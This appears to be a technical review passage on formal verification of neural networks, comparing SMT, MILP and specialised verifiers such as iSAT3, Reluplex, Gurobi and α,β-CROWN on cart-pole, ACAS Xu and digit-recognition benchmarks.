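A controller's output affects its next input, so a safety property of the controlled machine covers many consecutive runs of the network. In 2015, Scheibler and colleagues tested iSAT3 on a network that balances a pole on a moving cart. With a direct translation, the solver could check only 60 milliseconds of motion within the time limit. After they built the network and the physics into the solver as functions, it could check ten seconds for the simpler of their two properties.

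### The cart, the pole and the network

The cart moves left and right on a rail, carrying a pole that is free to tip over. In this version of the task, the pole starts almost upright, and the cart has to reach a certain part of the rail without dropping it. The state consists of the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The network takes these four numbers as input and sets the force on the cart for the next 20 milliseconds. It has two hidden layers of sigmoid neurons, though Scheibler and colleagues don't give the number of neurons.

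The equations of motion contain sines, cosines and products of variables, and the sigmoid contains an exponential. Solvers for linear arithmetic can't handle any of these. A ReLU controller would remove only the exponential. *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks* (2017) describes such a controller for the same task and analyses it with linear programming, but the equations for the cart and pole are still nonlinear.

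### Bounded model checking

Bounded model checking limits a query to a fixed number of time steps, k, known as the depth. If s₀ is the starting state and "step" stands for one run of the network followed by 20 milliseconds of physics, the query is:

```
s0 is an allowed starting state
s1 = step(s0),  s2 = step(s1),  ...,  sk = step(s(k-1))
sk is an unsafe state
```

All of these lines must hold at the same time, so the formula contains k copies each of the network and the physics. At depth 50, a 20-neuron network adds 1,000 neurons to the formula. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) warns that these copies can make an SMT problem intractable.

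SAT means that some run ends in an unsafe state. UNSAT excludes an unsafe state at step k, but not at earlier or later steps. Covering ten seconds therefore takes 500 queries, or one query with an "or" over all 500 steps, and neither option excludes an unsafe state after ten seconds.

### Interval constraint propagation in iSAT3

iSAT3 stores a lower and an upper limit for every variable and uses each constraint to narrow them. This is interval constraint propagation. Scheibler and colleagues illustrate it with h = x + y, where h lies between 1 and 9, x between 1 and 3, and y between 4 and 10:

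- x + y lies between 5 and 13, so h narrows to 5 to 9.
- h − x now lies between 2 and 8, so y narrows to 4 to 8.
- h − y lies between −3 and 5, which leaves x at 1 to 3.

The solver removes only impossible values, and it rounds lower limits down and upper limits up so that rounding can't exclude a solution. It first breaks long formulas into primitive constraints with one operation each. For example, y = sin(x) + x² becomes a = sin(x), b = x² and y = a + b, where a and b are auxiliary variables.

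Ordinary SMT solvers pass arithmetic constraints to a separate solver. In iSAT, which *Efficient Solving of Large Non-linear Arithmetic Constraint Systems with Complex Boolean Structure* introduced in 2007, the Boolean engine controls arithmetic propagation directly. Every bound, such as x ≤ 3, is a statement that the engine can set to true or false. The search keeps the DPLL(T) loop of guessing, propagating, learning from conflicts and backtracking, but applies it to intervals. When no existing statement is left to decide, the solver splits a variable's interval and keeps one part. It propagates through the primitive constraints as well as the clauses, and an empty interval counts as a conflict. For example, if h is at least 3 while x and y are each at most 1, then h = x + y cannot hold, and the solver learns the clause "h < 3, or x > 1, or y > 1".

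This avoids two weaknesses of DPLL(T) solvers. Limits pass through every operation, so propagation doesn't stall at an activation function. iSAT3 also creates new statements during the search, so Hadarean and colleagues' lower bound on lemmas, which assumes a fixed set of atoms, doesn't apply. But each new statement limits only one variable, so in the network that adds up absolute values, iSAT3 could record the useful fact r₁ + s₁ ≤ 1 only if the translation had given that sum its own auxiliary variable.

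### From 20 milliseconds of physics to 400 constraints

Translating the network was easy because iSAT3 supports every operation in it. The physics needed more work because iSAT3 doesn't support differential equations. Scheibler and colleagues started from the C++ simulator used to train the network. The simulator uses a Runge–Kutta method, which estimates the motion over a short interval by calculating the accelerations at several trial points and averaging the results.

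The simulator divides each 20-millisecond time step into ten 2-millisecond iterations. iSAT3 has no loops, so Scheibler and colleagues wrote out all ten iterations, which produced over 400 constraints per time step. Most of these describe the physics. Each iteration calculates the accelerations four times, with five equations each time, and updates the state with another 16 equations. That makes 36 equations per iteration and 360 per time step, before iSAT3 breaks them into primitive constraints.

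The translation also includes no margin for the Runge–Kutta method's error, so a proof from these formulas applies to the simulator. The real cart could behave slightly differently.

### Results of the direct translation

Each run had a limit of 900 seconds and 8000 MB of memory. The simple property concerns which states the system can reach from a given starting range, so most deductions run forwards, from inputs to outputs. The complex property concerns whether the system can reach a particular set of states, which also requires many backward deductions, from outputs to inputs.

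On the simple property, iSAT3 took 2.07 seconds at depth 1, 95.10 seconds at depth 2 and 660.12 seconds at depth 3, and it timed out at depth 4. On the complex property, it took 6.06 seconds at depth 1 and 78.04 seconds at depth 2, and it timed out at depth 3. At depth 10 and above, iSAT3 ran out of memory on the simple property in less than five minutes, after creating about 16.7 million Boolean variables. Depth 3 covers 60 milliseconds, far less time than an upright pole takes to fall.

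### Two faults in the propagation

Scheibler and colleagues traced the poor performance to two features of iSAT3. The first prevents endless propagation. Some constraints let a solver keep narrowing an interval by ever smaller amounts, so iSAT3 discards any new bound that improves on the old one by less than a set amount, called the minimum progress.

A small query shows how requiring a minimum progress can force the solver to split more. Suppose it has to decide whether x − x² can reach 0.251 for x between 0 and 1. The maximum is 0.25, so the answer is UNSAT, and propagation alone can prove it by narrowing the interval for x from both sides until no value is left. But each step narrows the interval less as the limits approach 0.5. With a minimum progress of 0.01, the solver stops propagating when x lies between about 0.41 and 0.60, and then has to split that interval into roughly a hundred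 pieces to finish the proof. Reducing the minimum progress would avoid these splits, but Scheibler and colleagues warn that on the cart-pole formulas it would add millions of new limits to the solver.

iSAT3 also does unnecessary work because of the order in which it updates bounds. It keeps a queue of variables whose bounds have changed and rechecks every constraint that contains them. Take the constraints h₁ = x + h₂ and h₂ = x². When x changes, the solver may update h₁, then h₂, and then h₁ again because h₂ has changed. Updating h₂ first would have saved a step. The cart-pole formulas contain hundreds of constraints with this structure, and each premature update can trigger others. Sorting the constraints from inputs to outputs isn't enough, because bounds also propagate backwards.

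### Five built-in functions

Most variables in the formula are intermediate results. At each time step, the rest of the query needs only the four state variables and the force. Scheibler and colleagues therefore added five functions to iSAT3, one to compute the network's force and four to compute the next position, velocity, angle and angular velocity. The solver no longer creates limits for hidden neurons or for the Runge–Kutta iterations, so it can't discard those limits or update them in a bad order.

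| Depth | Motion covered | Simple property | Complex property | Precision for the simple property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 s | 0.34 s | 0.41 s | standard double |
| 3 | 0.06 s | 0.40 s | 0.98 s | standard double |
| 5 | 0.1 s | 0.47 s | 3.80 s | standard double |
| 10 | 0.2 s | 0.70 s | 1.74 s | 64 bits |
| 100 | 2 s | 5.94 s | not tested | 128 bits |
| 500 | 10 s | 75.32 s | not tested | 1,024 bits |

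At depth 3, the simple property became about 1,650 times faster, and the number of Boolean variables fell from 187,804 to 361.

Greater depths required more precise numbers because every operation rounds its result outwards and later steps magnify the error. Extra bits reduce this rounding error but don't stop intervals from growing when the starting range is wide. The success at depth 500 therefore suggests the starting range was very narrow. Scheibler and colleagues don't state its size, and they report running times without saying which answers were SAT, UNSAT or inconclusive.

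They tested the complex property only up to depth 10, or 0.2 seconds of motion. They concluded that the method could handle only rather small depths and very basic safety properties. They singled out backward deductions through the network as very hard. A sigmoid output between 0.99 and 0.999 allows any input from 4.6 to 6.9, so a narrow output range can still leave a wide input range. That input is also a sum over the previous layer, and limiting the sum constrains each term only weakly.

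### How far the case explains the failures on ReLU networks

These timeouts came largely from the way iSAT3 handled limits. A solver can pass limits through every activation function and still fail if it stores too many of them, discards useful ones or computes them repeatedly. The number of phase patterns can't explain the timeouts, because the sigmoid has no linear pieces. Nor was iSAT3 weak in general. According to the University of Freiburg's list of Scheibler's publications, a commercial product uses it to find unreachable code in embedded software, where its developers report very good performance.

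It is unclear how much of this was due to the neural network. The physics produced most of the constraints, and Scheibler and colleagues replaced the physics and the network at the same time. A version with only the network built in would have separated the network's effect from that of the physics.

With built-in functions, the solver no longer has variables for the hidden neurons, so it can't split on them or learn clauses about them and has to split on the state instead. This is practical with four state variables, but an image network with 784 inputs has far too many dimensions to split this way.

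### A built-in sigmoid

Grundt and colleagues tested a smaller change to iSAT in 2022, on networks without a model of a physical system. iSAT has no division, so the usual encoding of a sigmoid is 1 = y·(1 + e⁻ˣ), which takes several primitive constraints per neuron. They added one built-in operation for the whole sigmoid. Because the sigmoid always increases, the operation can bound y by computing the sigmoid only at the two ends of the interval for x. If x lies between −1 and 2, then y lies between 0.27 and 0.88. If another constraint requires y to be at least 0.5, the inverse function raises the lower limit on x to 0.

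Both encodings lead to the same bounds, apart from rounding and discarded improvements, because x and y each occur only once in the formula. The comparison therefore mainly measures how much computation the intermediate steps take.

One group of 16 networks, with between 24 and 500 hidden neurons each, advised a train on emergency braking. Their inputs were the train's speed, its position and the position of the train ahead. Grundt and colleagues first ran four queries on each network, then a harder one to check whether the network always advises braking when the trains are less than 400 metres apart. Two larger networks, with 588 and 1,176 hidden neurons, recognised handwritten digits. The queries on these checked whether changing every pixel by up to 1% of its range could make a particular wrong digit score at least as high as the right one. Each query had a time limit of four hours.

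| Queries | Number | Finished with the usual encoding | Finished with the built-in sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train, first set | 64 | 32 | 36 |
| Train, harder property | 16 | 4 | 8 |
| Digits | 360 | 118 | 119 |

With the built-in sigmoid, iSAT3 proved the harder train property for six networks instead of two. The six included a network with four layers of 50 neurons but not the one with four layers of 12, so larger networks were again not always harder to verify. On the digit networks the built-in sigmoid made almost no difference, and Grundt and colleagues question whether it is worth the programming effort.

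These gains are far smaller than the 1,650-fold speed-up of 2015. The tests differ too much for a direct comparison, but most of the earlier gain probably came from the physics, or from hiding the whole network instead of simplifying one neuron at a time.

Grundt and colleagues also found that iSAT was slow to read long sums. It nested each addition inside the next, so a neuron with 784 inputs could become a chain of 783 additions. They changed the program to add terms in pairs, then add those sums in pairs, and so on, which reduces the longest chain to ten additions. This made both preprocessing and search faster, though sums of more than 4,096 terms still needed more than 16 GB of memory. Programs written for neural networks treat such a sum as one operation.

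### Closed-loop verification since 2015

One way to avoid unrolling is to find a function that proves safety for all time. Scheibler and colleagues planned to try Lyapunov's theory, in which a function assigns every state a number that falls along each path towards the resting point. Checking that the number falls from every state takes only one copy of the network. A barrier certificate is a similar function that defines a boundary no path can cross between the starting states and the unsafe ones.

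General-purpose solvers can check both kinds of function. *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates* (2020) used iSAT3, and replaced a smooth variant of the ReLU with linear pieces and error margins to speed up the solver. Grundt and colleagues found the opposite with boxes around the sigmoid, where only 26 of the 64 easier train queries finished. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) used dReal, another interval-based SMT solver, and reports severe bottlenecks near the resting point. A Lyapunov function's rate of change approaches zero there, so even a slight overestimate can hide that it is negative. The method therefore leaves out a small region around that point and covers it with a separate argument.

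Specialised verifiers can be much faster at this task. Li, Zhong and colleagues (*Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, 2025) extended α,β-CROWN, a neural network verifier based on bound propagation, to handle the derivatives in a Lyapunov condition. The extended verifier was 40 to 10,000 times faster than dReal on the systems they verified. They also changed the verification procedure to avoid repeated searches for the right threshold, so better propagation may not explain the whole speedup.

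Reachability tools avoid unrolling in another way, by computing a region that contains every state the system can reach after one step and starting the next step from that region. The tool handles the network once per step instead of searching through hundreds of linked copies of it, but any overestimate carries over and can grow. *Verisig* (2018) used the fact that the sigmoid satisfies the differential equation y′ = y(1 − y) to model the network as another physical system, so that an existing reachability tool can analyse it together with the machine it controls.

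Tools of this kind now dominate the annual competition for closed-loop verification. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) describes five tools on 12 benchmarks. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) covers four of those tools on the same benchmarks and reports almost no change in which problems they could solve. None of the tools is a general-purpose SMT solver. The networks are still small, with at most about a thousand neurons and five hidden layers.

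The tool CORA proved the property in 33 seconds for one of these problems, a quadrotor whose controller has 192 sigmoid neurons. CROWN-Reach, which builds on α,β-CROWN, took 58 minutes after dividing the starting range into 1,024 parts, and JuliaReach succeeded only on a much smaller range. The training method also affects how long verification takes. CORA needed 412 seconds for a robot-navigation network with ordinary training, but 2.3 seconds for one of the same size trained on whole sets of states.

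The competition also includes a cart-pole problem with the same 20-millisecond control step as the 2015 study. The controller has to bring the cart and pole almost to rest at the centre of the rail within eight seconds and keep them there until the end of the ten-second run, which has 500 steps. Only CORA verified it, in 227 seconds, and only after its developers shrank the starting range to 40% of its width in each of the four dimensions, or about 2.6% of its volume. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that the problem is hard because the control steps are so frequent, and overestimates can accumulate at each one.

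## Direct comparisons with a specialised verifier on aircraft-avoidance networks

Pulina and his colleagues compared SMT solvers only with one another, so the queries on which all of them timed out may have been too hard for any method. In 2017, Katz and colleagues made a comparison that could rule this out, running four SMT solvers, Gurobi and Reluplex, a verifier they had written for ReLU networks, on one set of queries about an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Reluplex answered every query within 93 seconds, while most of the other runs reached the four-hour limit.

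### The networks and the queries

The ACAS Xu system recommends turns to an unmanned aircraft when another aircraft is nearby. An earlier design looked up the advice in a table of more than 2 GB, which may be too large for certified aircraft computers. As a possible replacement, developers trained 45 networks that together take up less than 3 MB. Each network covers one combination of the previous advice (five options) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values).

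Each network takes five inputs: the distance between the aircraft, two angles and the two speeds. It has 300 ReLUs in six layers of 50. It outputs a score for each of five options: staying on course, or making a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The option with the lowest score becomes the advice.

Katz and colleagues picked two of these networks arbitrarily and wrote eight queries, each to check whether a particular score can be at least some constant c. All eight are satisfiable. The table gives the running times in seconds, with a dash for a timeout.

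| Solver | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVC4 | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Z3 | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Yices | 1 | 37 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| MathSAT | 2,040 | 9,780 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Gurobi | 1 | 1 | 1 | – | – | – | – | – |
| Reluplex | 8 | 2 | 7 | 7 | 93 | 4 | 7 | 9 |

The general-purpose solvers timed out in 33 of their 40 runs, but Gurobi was faster than Reluplex on all three queries it solved, and Yices was faster on query 1.

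### Why the other solvers timed out

Katz and colleagues attribute the SMT solvers' results to exact arithmetic and to the lack of direct support for ReLUs. Exact arithmetic is probably the smaller factor. Reluplex solved query 4 in 7 seconds, so an SMT solver taking the same steps 2,000 times more slowly would still have finished within four hours. Gurobi, which uses floating-point arithmetic, also timed out on five of the eight queries.

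According to its logs, Gurobi was quick whenever it could solve a query without case splitting and timed out whenever it had to split. One would expect this with a very large M, because each split then barely tightens the relaxation.

A large M also casts some doubt on Gurobi's three successes, because it can make the solver accept a false counterexample. Katz and colleagues don't mention running Gurobi's solutions through the networks. SAT was the right answer in all three cases, but the inputs Gurobi returned may not have been real solutions. Bunel and colleagues later found false counterexamples from a direct Gurobi encoding on a different network, though none on ACAS Xu.

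### What Reluplex did differently

Reluplex extends the simplex method with rules for ReLUs. Simplex lets variables temporarily violate their bounds and repairs them one at a time, and Reluplex handles ReLUs the same way. It uses separate variables for a ReLU's input and output, lets their values violate the ReLU relation, and later changes one of them to restore it. It splits on a ReLU's phase only after repairing that ReLU five times, so most ReLUs are never split. It also tightens bounds after every pivot, and more thoroughly every few thousand pivots. If a new bound contradicts an earlier split, Reluplex can undo several splits at once.

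For example, this can avoid splitting altogether on the two-ReLU network that computes |x|. The query is whether the output y can reach 0.5 when x lies between 0 and 1. Every variable starts at 0.

1. Reluplex raises y to 0.5. Because y is the sum of the two ReLU outputs, it also raises the output of the ReLU on x to 0.5. That ReLU's input is still 0, so the ReLU constraint is broken.
2. It repairs the ReLU by raising its input to 0.5.
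3. This input has to equal x, so x becomes 0.5 too.
4. The other ReLU's input has to equal −x, so it becomes −0.5. Its output is already 0, which is correct.

All constraints now hold, and Reluplex returns SAT with x = 0.5. An SMT solver using the if-then-else encoding would have had to choose a phase for each neuron.

On the real safety properties, Reluplex did have to split, but Katz and colleagues often found that after splits on about 10% of the ReLUs (about 30 of 300), bound tightening settled the phases of the rest. The phases in a trained network therefore depend heavily on one another. Neither the if-then-else encoding nor the big-M encoding represents these dependencies explicitly, but Reluplex could recover many of them by tightening bounds.

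The number of splits varied widely between properties. One property is that the network never recommends staying on course when a slower aircraft is directly ahead and moving away. Reluplex proved it for 42 networks, with an average of 570 splits and five minutes each. Another property limits the score for staying on course when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Proving this took an average of about 37,000 splits and 2.7 hours on each of 41 networks, and Reluplex timed out on the other four. The maximum depth of nested splits averaged 47 across these 41 proofs. A full search to that depth would have about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ branches, so Reluplex must have ruled out nearly all of them before reaching that depth.

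### Weaknesses of the comparison

Eight queries on two networks are a small sample, and it is less informative because all eight are SAT. A solver can sometimes answer a SAT query without reasoning about phases. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that SobolBox found 42 of the 47 violations in the competition's ACAS Xu queries. SobolBox treats the network as a black box and looks for violations by sampling and numerical optimisation. Some of the eight queries in the 2017 comparison may have been just as easy to answer by sampling.

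The timeouts may still partly reflect the difficulty of proofs. If an SMT solver makes a wrong guess early on, it has to prove that no solution exists in that part of the search before it can leave it. This is an UNSAT problem, with the same difficulties of long lemmas and missing bounds. But the comparison doesn't show how often this happened, or whether the solvers were just unlucky in their guesses.

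The queries were also much easier than the ones Reluplex was built for, and it took only 137 seconds to get through all eight. Six of the ten safety properties in the same paper each concern a single network, and Reluplex finished none of them within four hours. It spent about 50 hours on one and timed out on another that covers almost every position of the other aircraft. Katz and colleagues had to split some properties into several queries, so these totals don't show that every query would have taken more than four hours. Still, Reluplex's results would have been much less impressive on this harder set.

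The encoding is the most serious weakness in this comparison as a test of the solvers. Katz and colleagues gave Gurobi a very large M, and they gave neither Gurobi nor the SMT solvers bounds on the hidden neurons. Reluplex also started without upper bounds on these neurons, but it derived them throughout the search. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of a weak solver from that of a weak encoding. Katz and colleagues also chose Reluplex's threshold of five repairs by experiment, but they mention no tuning of the other solvers.

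These results support a narrower conclusion than Katz and colleagues draw in their introduction, which describes network verification as experimentally beyond the reach of general-purpose tools. *Conv-Reluplex*, by Xu, Li and colleagues, repeats that claim almost unchanged without retesting it.

### A larger comparison on the same networks

Bunel and colleagues tested 188 ACAS Xu properties, some true and some false, with a limit of two hours on a single processor core. They compared Reluplex with Ehlers's verifier Planet and with two Gurobi encodings, one of which had much tighter bounds on each neuron. Reluplex did best among these existing approaches, solving 149 properties (79.26%). This confirms its lead over Gurobi on a larger and more varied set of queries, but even the specialised verifier failed on about a fifth of them.

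BaBSB, a new method by Bunel and colleagues, did best in the test, solving 185 properties (98.40%) within one hour. It reached Reluplex's success rate in about a hundredth of the time. BaBSB is a branch-and-bound program in Python that calls Gurobi to solve its linear programs. Two of the less successful methods also used Gurobi. Gurobi's linear programming was good enough, and the results differed because of how the programs around it computed bounds and chose splits.

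Each method's time per branch-and-bound node, measured on a sample of 20 properties, supports the same conclusion. The last column shows how many nodes each method could explore in two hours at that speed.

| Method | Seconds per node | Nodes in two hours |
|---|---|---|
| BaBSB | 1.81 | 4,000 |
| Reluplex | 0.30 | 24,000 |
| Gurobi with better bounds | 0.017 | 420,000 |
| Planet | 0.0015 | 4.8 million |

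BaBSB took the longest per node but solved the most properties. It solved 185 properties in an hour, which was only enough time for about 2,000 nodes. Gurobi could explore 200 times as many nodes in its two hours but solved fewer properties. Getting more information from each node would therefore have helped a general solver much more than processing nodes faster.

BaBSB spends its time computing bounds. It splits the range of an input instead of a neuron's phase, then recomputes every neuron's bounds and rebuilds all the triangle relaxations for the smaller range. It chooses which input to split by quickly estimating the bounds each split would give, which cuts the number of search nodes about tenfold. Bunel and colleagues removed these features one at a time to see which mattered. Splitting inputs instead of phases made little difference by itself. A version that split phases, as Planet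 does, but rebuilt the relaxations at every search node did far better than Planet, which builds its relaxation only once.

Input splitting suits ACAS Xu because the networks have only five inputs. In *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019), Bunel, Lu and colleagues explain that earlier rules for choosing an input to split were either too slow with many inputs or ineffective on convolutional networks, so they developed a new rule for splitting on ReLUs. BaBSB's success rate on ACAS Xu doesn't carry over to networks with hundreds of inputs.

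Planet's results also show how much a comparison can depend on the mix of SAT and UNSAT queries. Planet solved none of the SAT properties on ACAS Xu, because it has no quick search for counterexamples and returns one only after assigning a phase to every neuron. Although it is a specialised verifier, it might have done as badly as CVC4 and Z3 on the eight queries of 2017.

Bunel and colleagues also created 27 further properties for networks that tell odd from even handwritten digits, most with around 100 hidden neurons. No method solved more than half of these properties. Every method took longer when the network had more inputs or wider layers, or when the property held or failed by a smaller margin. Bunel and colleagues take this to mean that some properties are hard for any solver. But all the methods tested were forms of branch and bound that relax each neuron separately, so they could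 also share a weakness.

### Specialised verifiers in 2026

Verifiers have improved so much that the standard ACAS Xu queries no longer separate the best ones. The 2026 competition used 186 of these queries, covering ten properties, with a limit of 116 seconds per query. Three of the thirteen competing tools solved every query: α,β-CROWN; PyRAT, which tracks regions of possible values through the network; and Vibecheck, which combines several methods. The table shows their results alongside those of four other tools, including NeuralSAT, which is built like an SMT solver; nnenum, which runs without a graphics processor; and SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that never splits.

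| Tool | Properties proved, of 139 | Violations found, of 47 | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vibecheck | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| CORA | 137 | 47 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 139 | 44 | 0 |
| nnenum | 139 | 44 | 1 |
| SuperSimple | 54 | 38 | 0 |

The first 45 queries in the results appear to test the property on which Reluplex averaged 2.7 hours per network and timed out four times. PyRAT proved each query in under three seconds, excluding start-up time. Some of the speedup comes from hardware, since PyRAT used a graphics processor. But nnenum ran on a machine with 64 virtual processors and no graphics processor, and its results suggest that better algorithms also matter.

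SuperSimple's score roughly indicates how many queries need a search. The tool looks for a violation by following the network's gradient, then tries to prove the property with bound propagation alone. These two steps settled half of the 186 queries, including 54 proofs. The other 85 proofs needed tighter bounds or case splitting.

NeuralSAT keeps the DPLL(T) design of solvers such as Z3, but its arithmetic solver bounds the network's values by approximating the whole network. It solved all but three of the 186 queries, so the DPLL(T) design itself did not cause the SMT solvers of 2017 to fail on these networks. NeuralSAT was less reliable elsewhere in the competition, where it gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, nearly all on a set of text-classification queries.

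No general-purpose SMT or MILP solver entered on its own, so the results don't show how far behind such solvers would be today. Several tools use them for part of the work. α,β-CROWN passes some smaller networks to a MILP solver after computing tight bounds for every neuron, and SobolBox uses Z3 to read the input ranges and check its estimated output ranges against the property.

Across the 24 sets of queries in the main track, α,β-CROWN came first with 2,344 of a possible 2,400 points and solved 3,164 of 3,373 queries. Vibecheck came second with 2,279 points and no penalties. According to Ladner and colleagues, its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool. One reason to translate a problem for a general solver was to avoid the work of building a specialised one, but for neural networks that now takes much less work.

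## Experiments that kept the solver and changed the encoding

Between 2017 and 2019, several groups came closer to separating the effects of the solver and the encoding by giving one solver the same queries in different encodings. The encodings were all exact, so switching between them could change only how hard it was to find the correct answers.

### Vehicle-collision queries with and without extra constraints

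Ehlers used 500 queries about a network that predicts whether two moving vehicles will collide. According to Bunel and colleagues, the queries came from binary searches for the largest region around a training example in which the network's prediction stays the same. A binary search closes in on the point where the answer changes from UNSAT to SAT, so some of the queried properties held or failed by a very small margin.

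Ehlers gave the queries to the SMT solver Yices 2.5.2 and the MILP solver Gurobi 7.02, with a limit of one hour each. In one version, the solvers received only the network and the property. In the other, they also received linear constraints based on bounds that Ehlers had computed for each neuron in advance. The bounds came from interval arithmetic, followed by repeated rounds of two linear programs per neuron, with tighter triangle relaxations in each round.

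For example, suppose an input x between −1 and 1 feeds two ReLUs, r = ReLU(x) and s = ReLU(−x), and a neuron in the next layer has the sum z = r + s − 1.2. Interval arithmetic puts r and s between 0 and 1, so the bounds on z are −1.2 and 0.8, and the neuron's phase is undecided. The triangles add r ≤ (x + 1)/2 and s ≤ (1 − x)/2, so r + s is at most 1. The linear program's upper bound on z is therefore −0.2, so the neuron is always inactive.

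Without the extra constraints, Yices and Gurobi were both too slow for practical use, and Z3 did much worse than Yices. With the constraints, Yices improved, and Gurobi was slightly faster than Planet, Ehlers's specialised verifier, in most cases.

The running example of absolute values shows how much such constraints can help an SMT solver. With 30 inputs, the plain encoding needs more than a billion lemmas. Adding one triangle inequality per ReLU, 60 in all, limits the sum of each pair of ReLUs to 1. Simplex can then add these limits to bound the output by 30, below the query's threshold of 45, before the Boolean engine assigns any phases. The inequalities follow from the network, so they don't change the set of solutions.

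Planet searches much as an SMT solver does. It assigns phases one neuron at a time, uses linear programming to check whether the phases chosen so far are consistent, and learns from conflicts. As Bunel and colleagues note, it has no rule for deciding which neuron to split on first. Developers of MILP solvers have worked on such rules for decades, which may be why Gurobi came out slightly ahead once it had similar constraints. On these queries, a general-purpose solver matched a specialised one without a new algorithm.

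When Bunel and colleagues later ran the same 500 queries, most methods finished in about ten seconds. Even a direct Gurobi encoding was quick, though it returned several false counterexamples. Ehlers had found plain Gurobi too slow, but the two plain encodings probably differed, since Bunel and colleagues passed each max(0, x) to Gurobi and let it build its own relaxation.

Ehlers also tested a network for recognising handwritten digits, which had 2¹⁶² phase patterns, or about 6 × 10⁴⁸. Even with the extra constraints, Gurobi could not answer one query on this network within four hours, and neither could Planet.

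### Three sets of limits for one MILP solver

*Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess, 2017) compared three versions of a big-M encoding in CPLEX. The main tests used digit-recognition networks with two or four hidden layers of 50 ReLUs. For each query, CPLEX had up to one hour on 12 threads to determine whether a small change to a given image could make at least two other digits score as high as the right one.

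The first version used M = 10,000 for every neuron. The second used interval arithmetic to choose a separate M for each neuron. The third computed tighter limits by solving a small MILP for each neuron that covered only the few layers before it. It also made CPLEX branch on neurons in the early layers first, because their phases influence those of all later neurons.

| Hidden layers | Queries | Solved with M = 10,000 | Solved with interval limits | Solved with multi-layer limits and branching order |
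|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 50 | 10 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| 4 of 50 | 10 | 3 | 4 | 8 |

Adding interval limits made surprisingly little difference. It led to one extra counterexample but no extra proofs, and it slowed some queries. One likely reason is that CPLEX's presolve can do similar interval arithmetic, so the solver would have computed most of these limits anyway.

The third version proved 12 properties, while the other two proved seven each. Three proofs took more than seven minutes with M = 10,000 but no more than 41 seconds with the multi-layer limits and branching order. Cheng and colleagues introduced these two changes together, so the results don't show how much each contributed. They report a speed-up of about 100-fold over plain encodings. In these tests, the gain was at most 14-fold where both versions finished and at least 66-fold on one query where the plain version timed out.

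The tighter limits helped only with proofs. On all six of the digit queries with a known violation, the third version was slower than at least one of the others. In one case, CPLEX found a counterexample in half a second with M = 10,000 but took more than five minutes with the third version. Computing tight limits takes time, and a solver can happen to reach a counterexample early without them.

Tjeng and colleagues are right that the small MILPs give correct limits even if the solver doesn't finish them. Cheng and colleagues write that the solver has to finish. Branch and bound keeps a proven upper bound on the maximum while it runs. If the solver has shown that a neuron's sum can't exceed 3.1, that limit is safe to use even if the true maximum is 2.8. A modeller can therefore stop each small problem after a few seconds and use the limit it has reached.

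### MILP results on larger networks

Other studies from this period reported success with larger networks but didn't compare encodings. *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks*, by Lomuscio and Maganti, used the one-variable big-M encoding in Gurobi 7.0. Most queries on controllers for pendulums and similar machines took less than a second, and the slowest took 47 seconds. Lomuscio and Maganti conclude that their encoding is much more efficient than the MILP encoding Katz and colleagues tested, because theirs handled more than 500 ReLUs "with ease" and the earlier one had been shown on only 300.

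That comparison is weak because the queries were very different. The network with more than 500 ReLUs classified news articles and had a single hidden layer. Lomuscio and Maganti fixed all but 50 of its 1,000 inputs and searched for an input they already knew existed. One of their cart-pole queries fixed all four inputs, so running the network once would have answered it. Many neurons were probably stable as well. For example, a pendulum controller with 96 ReLUs needed only 41 to 48 binary variables.

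The encoding did guard against rounding errors. Each neuron's constraints allowed a small amount of slack, and Gurobi minimised the total slack instead of solving a problem with no objective. A solution counted if the total stayed below a tolerance, usually 10⁻⁶. Without slack, a rounding error could make a real violation look impossible and lead to a false proof.

*Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks* (Dutta, Jha and colleagues, 2017) tested how network structure affects difficulty. Its tool, Sherlock, finds the range of a network's output by alternating between two searches. The first follows the network's gradient uphill until the output stops rising. In the second, Gurobi looks for any input whose output is higher by a set margin. If Gurobi finds one, the uphill search resumes from that input. Otherwise, Sherlock has its upper limit.

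The experiment used 100 random networks for each of 14 settings, with nonzero weights drawn uniformly from −1 to 1 and a time limit of 20 minutes per network. The table shows two of the network shapes. Its third column, calculated from these settings, gives the average sum of the positive weights into a neuron after the first hidden layer.

| Hidden layers | Share of weights that are not zero | Average total of positive weights | Solved, of 100 |
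|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 5% | 0.13 | 100 |
| 8 of 10 | 20% | 0.5 | 100 |
| 8 of 10 | 50% | 1.25 | 64 |
| 8 of 10 | 80% | 2 | 44 |
| 8 of 10 | 95% | 2.4 | 40 |
| 5 of 50 | 5% | 0.63 | 99 |
| 5 of 50 | 20% | 2.5 | 8 |
| 5 of 50 | 40% | 5 | 8 |
| 5 of 50 | 50% | 6.3 | 0 |

For both shapes, the success rate drops once the total passes 1. Interval bounds also start to grow from layer to layer at that point, so the results fit the theory that loose bounds cause MILP solvers to fail. They don't prove it, because networks with few connections are also simpler in other ways.

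Sherlock solved none of the random networks with 250 neurons and half of their weights nonzero, but it solved a trained network with six layers of 250 neurons in less than ten minutes. The trained network had only two inputs, compared with ten for the random networks, and had learned a fairly simple function.

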